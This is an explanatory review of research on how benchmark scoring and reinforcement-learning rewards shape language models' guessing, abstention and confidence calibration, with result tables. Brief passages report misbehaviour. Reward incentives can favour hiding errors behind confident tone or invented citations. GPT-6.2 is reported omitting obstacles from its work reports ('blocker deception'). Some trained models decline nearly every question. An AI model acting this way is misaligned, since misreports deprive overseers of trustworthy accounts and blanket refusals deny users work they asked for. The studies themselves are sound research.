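A larger penalty can compensate for missed errors. To get a threshold of 50% when raters catch 40% of errors, a developer would need a penalty of 4 points instead of 1. But raters catch some kinds of errors more often than others. If they catch 90% of arithmetic errors and 10% of errors about obscure history, the same 4-point penalty sets the threshold at 78% for arithmetic, while guessing about obscure history always scores better than abstaining. The model would then decline some arithmetic questions that it should answer and still make up answers about history.

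Training of this kind would also favor whatever makes errors harder to notice. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being right and *L* is 1. If raters catch 60% of its errors, answering earns −0.08 points on average, so it should decline. If a confident tone or an invented citation reduced the share caught to 40%, answering would earn 0.28 points on average. Raters may also dislike "I don't know" because it doesn't help them. If they gave it −0.2 points instead of 0, the threshold for answering at *L* = 1 would fall from 50% to 40% even if they caught every error.

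The strength of these effects depends on how often raters miss errors and how they respond to doubt, and Kalai and colleagues measure neither. They note that RLHF has reduced some errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. This fits the formula, because raters are likely to recognize a well-known conspiracy theory, while an invented birthday for an obscure person is much harder to catch.

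Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and the later one was noticeably less so. Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same work, attributes such damage to post-training that treats "I don't know" like an error. The GPT-4 comparison can't confirm this, since it doesn't separate the effect of the reward for guessing from everything else that changed. The result also may not hold for current models, because GPT-4 didn't write a long chain of thought before answering, and Yoon and colleagues found better calibration in reasoning models than in ordinary ones.

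### How often frontier models guess

AA-Omniscience, the factual test from Artificial Analysis, reports accuracy separately from the tendency to guess. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. Its net score corresponds to *L* = 1.

The hallucination rate means little without the accuracy, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. According to Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in September 2026, at 1%.

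The table follows the most accurate model at three points in 2026. The April and September results are from the original version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. Version 1.1, released in October, omits questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it. The last three columns are calculated from the published accuracy and net score, which are rounded. The break-even penalty is the value of *L* above which the model would have scored higher by declining every question.

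| Model | Results | Accuracy | Net score | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | April, v1 | 57% | 20 | 37% | 86% | 1.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | September, v1 | 67% | 43 | 24% | 73% | 2.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | v1.1 | 79% | 67 | 12% | 57% | 6.6 |

The most accurate models now answer more questions correctly and guess less often when they lack the answer. But if each error lost 9 points, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − (12 × 9) = −29 per 100 questions, unless it declined to answer more often.

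Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have hallucination rates of only 4%, so a frontier model need not guess often. Their net scores are lower than Fable 5.2's, but which kind of model is preferable depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. For example, a hypothetical model with 40% accuracy and a 4% hallucination rate would give 2.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, for a net score of about 38, compared with Fable 5.2's 67. It would outscore Fable 5.2 if the penalty were above about 4 points.

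Leaked questions probably don't explain these results. Artificial Analysis publishes part of the test and keeps the rest private. Across 86 models, the average scores on the two parts differed by only 0.2 points.

For a model working as an agent, the equivalent of saying "I don't know" is often reporting that it couldn't do part of the job. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that in two tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. On most of OpenAI's other alignment tests, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

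Rewarding work for looking finished would encourage such omissions, for the same reason that raters who miss errors encourage guessing. That doesn't establish that the omissions in GPT-6.2 arose this way.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues don't think that more hallucination benchmarks will be enough, because a few of them can't outweigh all the tests that reward guessing. They would rather change the main tests, by penalizing errors and stating the penalty in each question. A question might say that a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, that "I don't know" scores 0, and that the model should therefore answer only if it is more than *t* confident. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for *t* = 75% as 2 points, but the formula gives 3.)

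Examiners should state the penalty for a wrong answer so that the model doesn't have to guess it. OpenAI's published guidelines rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, which is compatible with any penalty above zero. If two models knew the same facts but not the penalty, the more cautious one would do better on a test with a penalty of 9 points, and the one that guesses more would do better on a test with no penalty. When each question states its penalty, Chow's rule is the best policy for every question. Kalai and colleagues call following this rule behavioral calibration. An examiner can check for it by counting the model's right answers, errors and abstentions at each threshold, without asking the model how confident it is.

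The *Nature* version tests whether stated penalties would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. The method has a model answer a question twice and judge whether the two answers agree. If they do, the model gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows average scores per question on SimpleQA, first without the method and then with it.

| Model | No penalty, nothing stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | No penalty, stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
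|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With ordinary grading, the method lowers every model's score, so a developer who wants to climb a leaderboard has a reason to leave it out. With stated penalties, it raises every score. Some of this improvement has little to do with stating the penalty, since a hidden penalty of 1 point is enough to make the method worthwhile for all four models. When the question says that errors carry no penalty, the method has the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so the gains in that column come from a different procedure. The method also uses more compute, since it needs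 two answers and a comparison.

The benefit of stating the penalty for an error in the question is clearest in the scores without the method. This change alone raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18.

One objection is that real users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests without a stated penalty are closer to ordinary use in this respect. A model could learn to be careful when a prompt mentions points but still bluff when it doesn't. One alternative is a hidden penalty that depends on the situation, with a larger penalty for an error about an elevator's capacity than for one about the meaning of an acronym. This would test whether a model can judge the stakes itself, but the examiners would have to agree on how harmful each error is.

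Another objection is that models with a search engine will rarely need to guess. The reply is that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing whenever the search finds nothing, and that searching doesn't prevent mistakes such as miscounting letters.

It is less clear how much benchmarks influence the models that developers release. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its abstentions lowered its SimpleQA accuracy below o4-mini's, and Google's latest models rarely guess. Evidently developers can reduce guessing while most benchmarks still reward it. Hallucination tests may also matter more to developers than they did in 2025, since Anthropic now reports a net score for its models. Kalai and colleagues argue only that accuracy benchmarks make such improvements harder to adopt, and their experiment doesn't test whether different benchmarks would lead to different models.

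Dividing responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" is also crude, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. It ignores hedges, and it treats a date that is off by a day like one that is off by a century. Stated probabilities would capture more, but the researchers point out that these can sound odd, as when a model says it is 1/365 certain that someone's birthday is March 7.

Finally, a stated penalty helps only if the model acts on it. All four models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. Without the consistency check, each scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so declining every question would have scored higher.

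## What happens when training rewards "I don't know"?

Developers can build a penalty for wrong answers into the training reward instead of stating it in the question. A ternary reward has separate values for a right answer, an abstention and a wrong answer, most simply 1, 0 and −1. Models trained this way usually give far fewer wrong answers, but how many right answers they lose varies widely.

### How the reward changes an update

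Suppose GRPO samples two responses to a question, and one is "I don't know" while the other is a wrong answer. Binary grading gives both the same score, so both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. A ternary reward gives the abstention 0 and the wrong answer −1. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so their advantages are +1 and −1. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-response group like this to explain why the ternary reward works.

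The ternary reward also changes training when some answers are right. Binary grading made the model more likely to attempt hard problems like the earlier example, which had one right response, 11 wrong ones and four abstentions. With the ternary reward, the right answer gets an advantage of +2.71, each abstention +1.04 and each wrong answer −0.63. The 12 attempts average −0.35, so the model becomes less likely to attempt such problems. If eight responses were right, four wrong and four abstentions, each abstention would get −0.30. Abstentions get a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, which matches Chow's 50% threshold for a penalty of 1 point.

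Dividing by the standard deviation makes the size of the penalty matter only in groups that contain all three kinds of response. If the wrong answer in the group of two lost 10 points instead of 1, the advantages would still be +1 and −1.

Some researchers fix the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 point and vary the reward for abstaining. If abstaining earns *a*, the answering threshold is (1 + *a*)/2. Scoring abstentions at 0 and setting the penalty to (1 + *a*)/(1 − *a*) gives the same threshold. For example, an abstention reward of 0.5 and a 3-point penalty both set a 75% threshold.

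### Factual questions

Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and had another language model judge the answers. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B when it could also read retrieved documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Ternary reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

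Per 100 questions, the model trained with the ternary reward gave 20.1 fewer wrong answers and 3.7 fewer right answers than the model trained with the binary reward. It avoided more than five wrong answers for each right answer lost. If the binary-trained model had declined questions at random, it would have avoided only about two wrong answers for every three right answers lost.

The models also abstained more on three sets of factual questions that they hadn't trained on, though the loss of right answers was sometimes larger. Across all four sets, Qwen2.5 7B without documents answered 12.9% of questions wrongly after ternary training, compared with 70.6% after binary training, but it also answered fewer correctly (18.6% compared with 28.6%). Larger models had less room to improve. With documents, ternary training cut the wrong answers of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on CRAG from 27.1%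 to 18.2%.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. The last two columns below give the score per 100 questions if each wrong answer loses 1 or 3 points.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at *L* = 1 | Score at *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
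| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

They conclude that a neutral reward of 0 gives the best balance, but they measured the balance with a penalty of 1 point, the penalty a neutral reward trains for. With a penalty of 3 points, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 does best.

The result also depends on the judge. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language-model judge with a simple rule-based check, the trained model declined to answer about 96% of the questions. A strict check presumably marks many right answers as wrong because of their wording, so the model earns less reward for answering than it should.

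### Training at several penalties

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, first tested whether stating a penalty for wrong answers is enough to make models abstain without training. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, questions with penalties of 1 to 100 points. On school math problems, the models almost never abstained. On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model abstained at any penalty, although they got between 6% and 36% wrong. At a penalty of 100 points, a model that gets 6% wrong averages about −5 points per question.

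Abstention was more common on harder questions. GPT-4o declined to answer 5% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA with no stated penalty and 21% with a penalty of 100 points.

One of the math problems didn't give the size of one person's raise. DeepSeek-V3 pointed this out and wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply given the 5-point penalty, but still answered 99,076.92. The benchmark counts this as wrong, although it is the correct total if both people's salaries rose by the same 40%. Faulty or ambiguous questions like this matter at high penalties. With a 100-point penalty, even a perfect solver will score below zero if more than 1% of a test's reference answers are wrong.

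Mohamadi and colleagues then trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B with different penalties, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. The training problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The last two columns of the table compare each model with the one in the row above. Under Chow's rule, raising the penalty from 5 to 10 should make a model decline the questions on which it is between 83% and 91% likely to be right, so it should lose between 5 and 10 right answers for each wrong answer it avoids.

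| Training penalty | Right | Declined | Wrong | Right answers lost per wrong one avoided | Range under Chow's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | – | – |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 0.2 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 9 | 1 to 2 |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 4.8 | 2 to 5 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 7.6 | 5 to 10 |

Three of the four steps fit the rule. In the exception, wrong answers changed by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be noise between training runs. The models trained with penalties of 1, 2 and 5 performed almost identically. For example, when a wrong answer lost 2 points, the model trained with a penalty of 1 scored 0.753 per problem and the one trained with a penalty of 2 scored 0.749.

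Training a single model to handle every penalty worked less well than training a separate model for each. Mohamadi and colleagues put a randomly chosen penalty from 0 to 10 in each training prompt. The resulting model declined only 8 percentage points more problems at the highest penalty than at the lowest, compared with 34 points between the separately trained models. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the random ones, did slightly better. A model that ignores the stated penalty faces this average anyway, and ignoring the penalty is apparently easier to learn than adjusting to it. Training on questions that state penalties may therefore not be enough to make a model use them, which is a difficulty for the proposal to include them.

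### Running out of budget

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained the smaller Qwen3-1.7B on Knights and Knaves puzzles. Each puzzle describes five to seven people who either always tell the truth or always lie, and the model must work out which are which. With no penalty, it solved 84% and got about 15% wrong. With a penalty of 1 point, it solved 77.5%, declined 19.5% and failed on the remaining 3%. It declined about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones.

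These models had at most 4,096 tokens for each response. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B hit this limit on 90% of the hard puzzles and 25% of the easy ones. Running out of tokens was penalized 1.5 times as much as a wrong answer, so a model that was making no progress scored better if it abstained before the limit. Mohamadi and colleagues examined 44 abstentions. In 59% of them, the model gave time or effort as the reason, with phrases such as "This is taking too long." It described a logical dead end in only 14%.

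The model trained with a 1-point penalty learned when to give up on an attempt, but it could solve many of the puzzles it declined. When the researchers had it retry a puzzle after each abstention, up to 64 attempts in all, the share of puzzles it solved rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. Abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, and wrong answers rose by about 4 percentage points. At a penalty of 1 point, the extra attempts gained about 11 points per 100 puzzles before any deduction for compute.

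Mohamadi and colleagues also used abstentions to pass problems between models. They asked the model trained with the highest penalty first and moved to the next one whenever a model declined. On MATH, this chain answered 90.0% of problems correctly with an average of 1.58 queries. A majority vote among 16 responses from the model trained without a penalty got 91.1% right, but used about ten times as many queries. The last model in the chain almost always answers, so the full chain rarely abstains. It got 10.0% wrong, while stopping before the last model got 6.9% wrong and left 4.6% unanswered.

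### Small models and missing abstentions

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining in two small models, IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B. The table shows their results on medical multiple-choice questions as right / wrong / declined.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering threshold | Granite 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
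| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

Granite's sudden shift may be partly rational, although it looks like a training failure. Before training, Granite got 47% of the questions right when it had to answer. If it couldn't predict which questions it would get right, declining all of them would be the best policy at a threshold of 50% or more. Qwen3 started at 67.5%, above all four thresholds.

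Qwen3 was only moderately good at abstaining on the questions it would have got wrong. Before training, when it had the option to abstain, it got 65% right and 27% wrong. After training with an abstention reward of 0.3, it gave 17 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 17 fewer right ones. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

Rewarding abstention on MATH problems had no effect on Granite at first, because it almost never wrote "I don't know" and the algorithm had almost nothing to reinforce. Jha and colleagues therefore first trained it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this model got 35% of the problems right and 26% wrong, and declined 39%. They count this as progress because the original model had got about half the problems wrong. But reinforcement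 learning without the preliminary stage produced a model that got 66% right and 34% wrong. Per 100 problems, the model that learned to abstain gave 8 fewer wrong answers than this one, but also 31 fewer right answers. Its selective accuracy, the share of attempted problems it got right, was also lower, at 57%. Because the replaced answers were chosen at random, the preliminary examples could teach the model how often to decline but not which problems to decline.

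Choosing the labels more carefully did not help. When Jha and colleagues instead used "I don't know" as the label for questions that Granite had answered wrongly, the final model got 21% right and 34% wrong. They attribute this to the number of such labels, since about 60% of Granite's responses were abstentions before reinforcement learning began.

### Fitting the reward to what the model knows

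A fixed reward can also make a model too cautious early in training. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions that people had typed into Google, with rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Abstentions rose quickly and right answers fell. In the worst case, the model soon declined every question, and learning stopped because all its responses earned the same reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the rise in abstentions to the many groups of responses that contained only wrong answers and abstentions, where abstaining always earned the higher reward. But the effect can be temporary. One of Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle models, trained with a penalty of 10, declined 97% of the easy puzzles after 80 steps but only 10% after 300.

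One remedy is to reward abstention only when the model doesn't know the answer. Wei and colleagues tried this by sampling 256 responses to each training question before training, then rewarding abstention on questions where none of the responses was correct. This lowered Llama's score on CRAG from 37.2 to 32.7, which they attribute to the labels becoming outdated as the model learned.

KARL makes the same judgment during training, based on the responses in each GRPO group. If at least one response is right, right answers get a reward of 1, while wrong answers and abstentions get -1. If none is right, abstentions get 1 and wrong answers get -1. Training has two stages to keep the model from abstaining too much early on. In the first, half the questions use a binary reward, which provides no training signal when a group has no right answer. In the second, all questions use the new reward. When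 the first stage used only the binary reward, the model stopped abstaining altogether, so the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce.

This reward sets a much lower answering threshold than 50%. Suppose the other seven responses in a group of eight are all attempts, each with probability *p* of being right. An abstention earns 1 only if all seven fail, which has probability (1 − *p*)⁷. Another attempt earns 1 with probability *p*. Leaving aside GRPO's division by the standard deviation, attempting is better when *p* > (1 − *p*)⁷, or when *p* is above about 20%. A penalty of only a quarter of a point for a wrong answer would set the same threshold. The threshold is higher if some of the other responses are abstentions, and lower in larger groups.

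The results are consistent with a lower threshold.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, binary reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed ternary reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fixed ternary reward | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

Gao and colleagues' combined reliability score ranks KARL above the fixed reward for both models. If a right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero, KARL is better for Llama only if a wrong answer loses less than 1.5 points, and for Qwen only if it loses less than about 0.75. The case for KARL is stronger on biomedical questions, which weren't part of the training. On those questions, Llama gave 18.7 more right answers and 5.5 more wrong ones per 100 with KARL than with the fixed reward, so KARL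 was better for any penalty up to 3.4 points.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reward more gradually. It estimates *p* as the share of right answers among the attempts in a group. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1, an attempt earns 2*p* − 1 on average. The paper proposes a reward of 1 − 2*p* for abstaining, which is 1 if every attempt fails and −1 if every attempt succeeds.

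The new reward doesn't move the threshold. Abstaining is better when 1 − 2*p* > 2*p* − 1, or when *p* is below one half, as with a fixed reward of 0. Only the strength of the signal changes. At *p* = 20%, abstaining beats answering by 0.6 points with the fixed reward and by 1.2 points with the new one. Pan and colleagues object that the fixed reward treats all questions as equally difficult, but the expected reward for answering already depends on difficulty.

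Changing the reward directly weakens the signal from the few right answers to hard questions, because the higher reward for abstaining raises the group's average. Pan and colleagues therefore calculate advantages as usual, with a reward of 0 for abstaining, and then add 1 − 2*p* to the advantage of each abstention. In the group with one right answer, 11 wrong ones and four abstentions, this raises the advantage of abstaining from 1.04 to 1.88. In the group with eight right answers and four wrong ones, the advantage falls from −0.30 to −0.63. The addition never changes the advantage's sign, because both terms are positive when wrong answers outnumber right ones and negative when there are more right answers.

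The benefit was small. Pan and colleagues measured abstention with the F1 score, which combines the share of unanswerable questions a model declines with the share of its abstentions that are justified. On AbstentionBench, Llama 3.1 8B scored higher than it did with the fixed reward on 17 of the 31 test sets, about as many as chance would produce if the methods were equally good. Pan and colleagues trained each model only once, so they can't distinguish a small benefit from random variation.

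### Search agents

A model with a search engine can look for evidence and decline to answer if it finds none. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, often by combining facts from several pages. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.05. A model that started reinforcement learning without preparation ended up declining 99.9% of the questions. Under these rewards, abstaining is the better choice only when the chance of answering correctly is below 5%, so the model declined far too often. Declining is much easier to learn than searching successfully, and the model settled on it before it had learned to search.

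Training first on 5,000 example searches by a stronger model prevented this. Zhang and colleagues then set the reward for abstaining separately for each question, at 1 − *p*<sup>*γ*</sup>, where *p* is the success rate of an earlier version of the model that never abstained and *γ* is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. They also adjusted the reward when the model declined more or fewer questions than expected. Without that adjustment, answering has the higher expected reward when *p* > 1 − *p*<sup>*γ*</sup>, a threshold of 50% at *γ* = 1 and about 25% at *γ* = 0.2.

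| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| 1 − *p*<sup>*γ*</sup> with *γ* = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |
| 1 − *p*<sup>*γ*</sup> with *γ* = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% |

With *γ* = 0.2, the model avoided almost seven wrong answers for each right one it lost. It also gave 4 percentage points more right answers than with a fixed reward of 0.2, with nearly the same number of wrong ones. This suggests that matching the reward to the question helped the model choose when to decline. But because the reward depends only on the question, an agent gets the same reward for declining after finding the decisive page as after finding nothing, so the reward doesn't directly train it to judge the evidence it has retrieved.

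### Naming what is missing

An abstention is more useful when the user also learns what information would make the question answerable. In *Abstain-R1*, Zhai, Liang and Kang directly reward the model for explaining what is missing. One of their examples defines *x* by an equation and then asks for *x*² + *y*, without defining *y*. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earns 0.3 points, and a correct explanation of what is missing earns another 0.7. A small language model checks the explanation against a reference. On an answerable question, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and "I don't know" loses 1.

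They first trained Qwen2.5 3B on about 4,600 examples written by DeepSeek-V3. For reinforcement learning, they used the altered competition problems from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, with about 30% unanswerable questions.

| Model | Unanswerable questions declined | Declined with a correct explanation | Answerable questions declined | Answerable questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
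| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.4% | 0.6% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 55.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| Abstain-R1 without a penalty for needless abstention | 82.4% | 63.8% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.2% | 46.5% | 8.5% | 78.6% |

This is clear evidence that the trained model is better at telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones, because the original model declined the answerable ones more often. The improvement was smaller on a benchmark that the researchers hadn't used in training, where the model declined 40% of unanswerable questions, up from 30%, and 17% of answerable ones, up from 15%.

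The model learned to give explanations mostly from the examples. Without the initial training on them, it explained what was missing in only 8.5% of cases. Without the reward for explanations, it did so in 50.2% of cases, about 5 percentage points lower than with the reward.

Zhai and colleagues don't train the model to decline answerable problems that are too hard for it. If the model knows that a question is answerable, guessing always scores better than abstaining, however unlikely the guess is to be right. This gives the model a stronger incentive to guess than ordinary binary grading does.

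### Better discrimination or more refusals?

The results in the table are changes per 100 questions compared with training under a binary reward, unless it gives another comparison.

| Work | Reward: right / abstain / wrong | Answering threshold | Model size | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 1 / 0 / −1 | 50% | 3B to 70B | Factual questions | 20 fewer wrong, 4 fewer right (8B) |
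| Mohamadi and colleagues | 1 / 0 / −*L* | *L*/(1 + *L*) | 1.7B and 4B | Logic puzzles, math | On MATH, 5 fewer wrong and 1 fewer right at *L* = 1; 9 fewer wrong and 26 fewer right at *L* = 10 |
| Jha and colleagues | 1 / −0.95 to 0.3 / −1 | 2.5% to 65% | 2B and 4B | Medical questions, math | 17 fewer wrong, 17 fewer right than before training (4B, medical) |
| Gao and colleagues | 1 / 1 or −1 / −1 | About 20% in a group of 8 attempts | 7B and 8B | Factual questions | 27 fewer wrong, 14 fewer right (8B) |
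| Pan and colleagues | 1 / 0 / −1, plus 1 − 2*p* on the advantage of abstaining | 50% | 8B | AbstentionBench | Better F1 than the fixed ternary reward on 17 of 31 test sets |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 / 1 − *p*<sup>*γ*</sup> / 0 | 50% at *γ* = 1, about 25% at *γ* = 0.2 | 7B | Questions requiring search | 16 fewer wrong, 2 fewer right at *γ* = 0.2 |
| Zhai and colleagues | Answerable: 1 / −1 / 0; unanswerable: 0.3 to 1 for abstaining, otherwise 0 | None for questions known to be answerable | 3B | Answerable and unanswerable questions | Declined 68% of unanswerable questions, up from 9% before training |

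In most of these experiments, the models declined questions they were more likely than average to get wrong, so the gains don't come only from more refusals. But training may not have made the models better at recognizing their errors, since they may already have had this ability without using it. Wei and colleagues found that taking a majority vote among several responses from the untrained Llama reduced wrong answers and increased both right answers and abstentions, so its responses already contained some information about which answers to trust.

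A fairer test compares models that decline about the same share of questions. Mohamadi and colleagues made nearly this comparison on MATH. They trained another model to state its confidence and had it decline when that confidence was below Chow's threshold. At a penalty of 5 points, this model got 80.9% right and 5.8% wrong, compared with 81.8% and 5.2% for the model trained with the ternary reward. The two declined almost the same share of problems, so the ternary reward produced at most slightly better discrimination.

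At a penalty of 10 points, the ternary reward did much better. The model trained with it got 62.9% of problems right, compared with 42.7% for the confidence-based model, and both got just under 3% wrong. The confidence-based model declined 13% of problems at a cutoff of 83% and 55% at a cutoff of 91%, so many of its stated confidences lay between the two cutoffs. A slightly lower cutoff might have recovered many of the right answers it withheld.

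## Can a model be trained to state its confidence?

A ternary reward builds a single answering threshold into the model. If the model instead states a reliable probability with every answer, each user can apply their own threshold. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models to do this using Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR).

An RLCR model writes its chain of thought, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The prompt for factual questions tells it to list specific doubts in the analysis without trying to fix the answer. If *r* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

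*y* − (*r* − *y*)².

The first term is the usual reward for a correct answer, and the second subtracts the Brier score. Suppose a model's answer has a 60% chance of being correct.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |

In general, an answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected reward of *p*² − (*r* − *p*)². For any given answer, the honest report *r* = *p* is therefore best. The expected reward is then *p*², which increases with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If the model in the table switched to an answer with a 30% chance of being right, its expected reward would be at most 0.09. This argument requires correctness to have at least as much weight as the Brier score. Some other proper scoring rules don't guarantee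 this at any weight, because they can reward a deliberate error more than an unlikely guess.

RLCR trains a model to answer with low confidence rather than abstain. Even an answer with a 5% chance of being right has a slightly positive expected reward if the model states 5% confidence, while giving no answer at 0% confidence earns zero reward.

### Inside and outside the training domain

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The table also covers six other tasks, ranging from trivia and common sense to math and graduate-level science. Calibration error is in percentage points. The ranking score measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and a score of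 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking | Other tasks: accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR, separate classifier | 63.0% | 7 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 21 | 0.68 |
| Abstention reward | 62.1% | 31 | 0.61 | 54% | 35 | 0.59 |
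| RLVR, then Brier score only | 0% | 0 | – | 0% | 0 | – |
| RLVR, then Brier score on the analysis and confidence only | 62.0% | 8 | 0.53 | 52.8% | 25 | 0.57 |

The RLVR model stated close to 100% confidence almost every time, so its confidence didn't help identify errors. RLCR was nearly as accurate on HotpotQA and far better calibrated. It also slightly outperformed the classifier, a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B that read the RLVR model's responses and predicted whether they were right. Using that classifier requires running two large models.

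MIT's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, a summary for general readers, reports that RLCR reduced calibration error by up to 90%, but that figure is for HotpotQA. On the other tasks, RLCR reduced the average error by a little over half compared with RLVR, and the remaining error includes both overconfidence and underconfidence. On CommonsenseQA, the RLCR model was right 91% of the time, with a calibration error of 30 points. Overconfidence can account for at most 9 of those points, since only 9% of the answers were wrong, so the model was mostly underconfident. On SimpleQA, it was right only 12% of the time, with an error of 34 points, most of which must be overconfidence. The model evidently didn't adjust its confidence enough to how easy or hard an unfamiliar set of questions was.

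On a SimpleQA question about who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, the RLVR model named the wrong person with 100% confidence. The RLCR model answered "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with 25% confidence and wrote in its analysis that this was not a well-known name in oceanography. RLCR training added a warning that a user could act on, although the model still made up a name.

Damani and colleagues also trained models on 15,000 math problems. On math, RLCR and the separate classifier both had calibration errors of 10 points, but the classifier ranked answers better (0.78 compared with 0.67). RLCR ranked answers as well as the classifier when the researchers first trained the model on 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. But this extra stage lowered accuracy on other kinds of questions from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer and then put an unrelated number in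 the answer field. A one-line warning in the prompt brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

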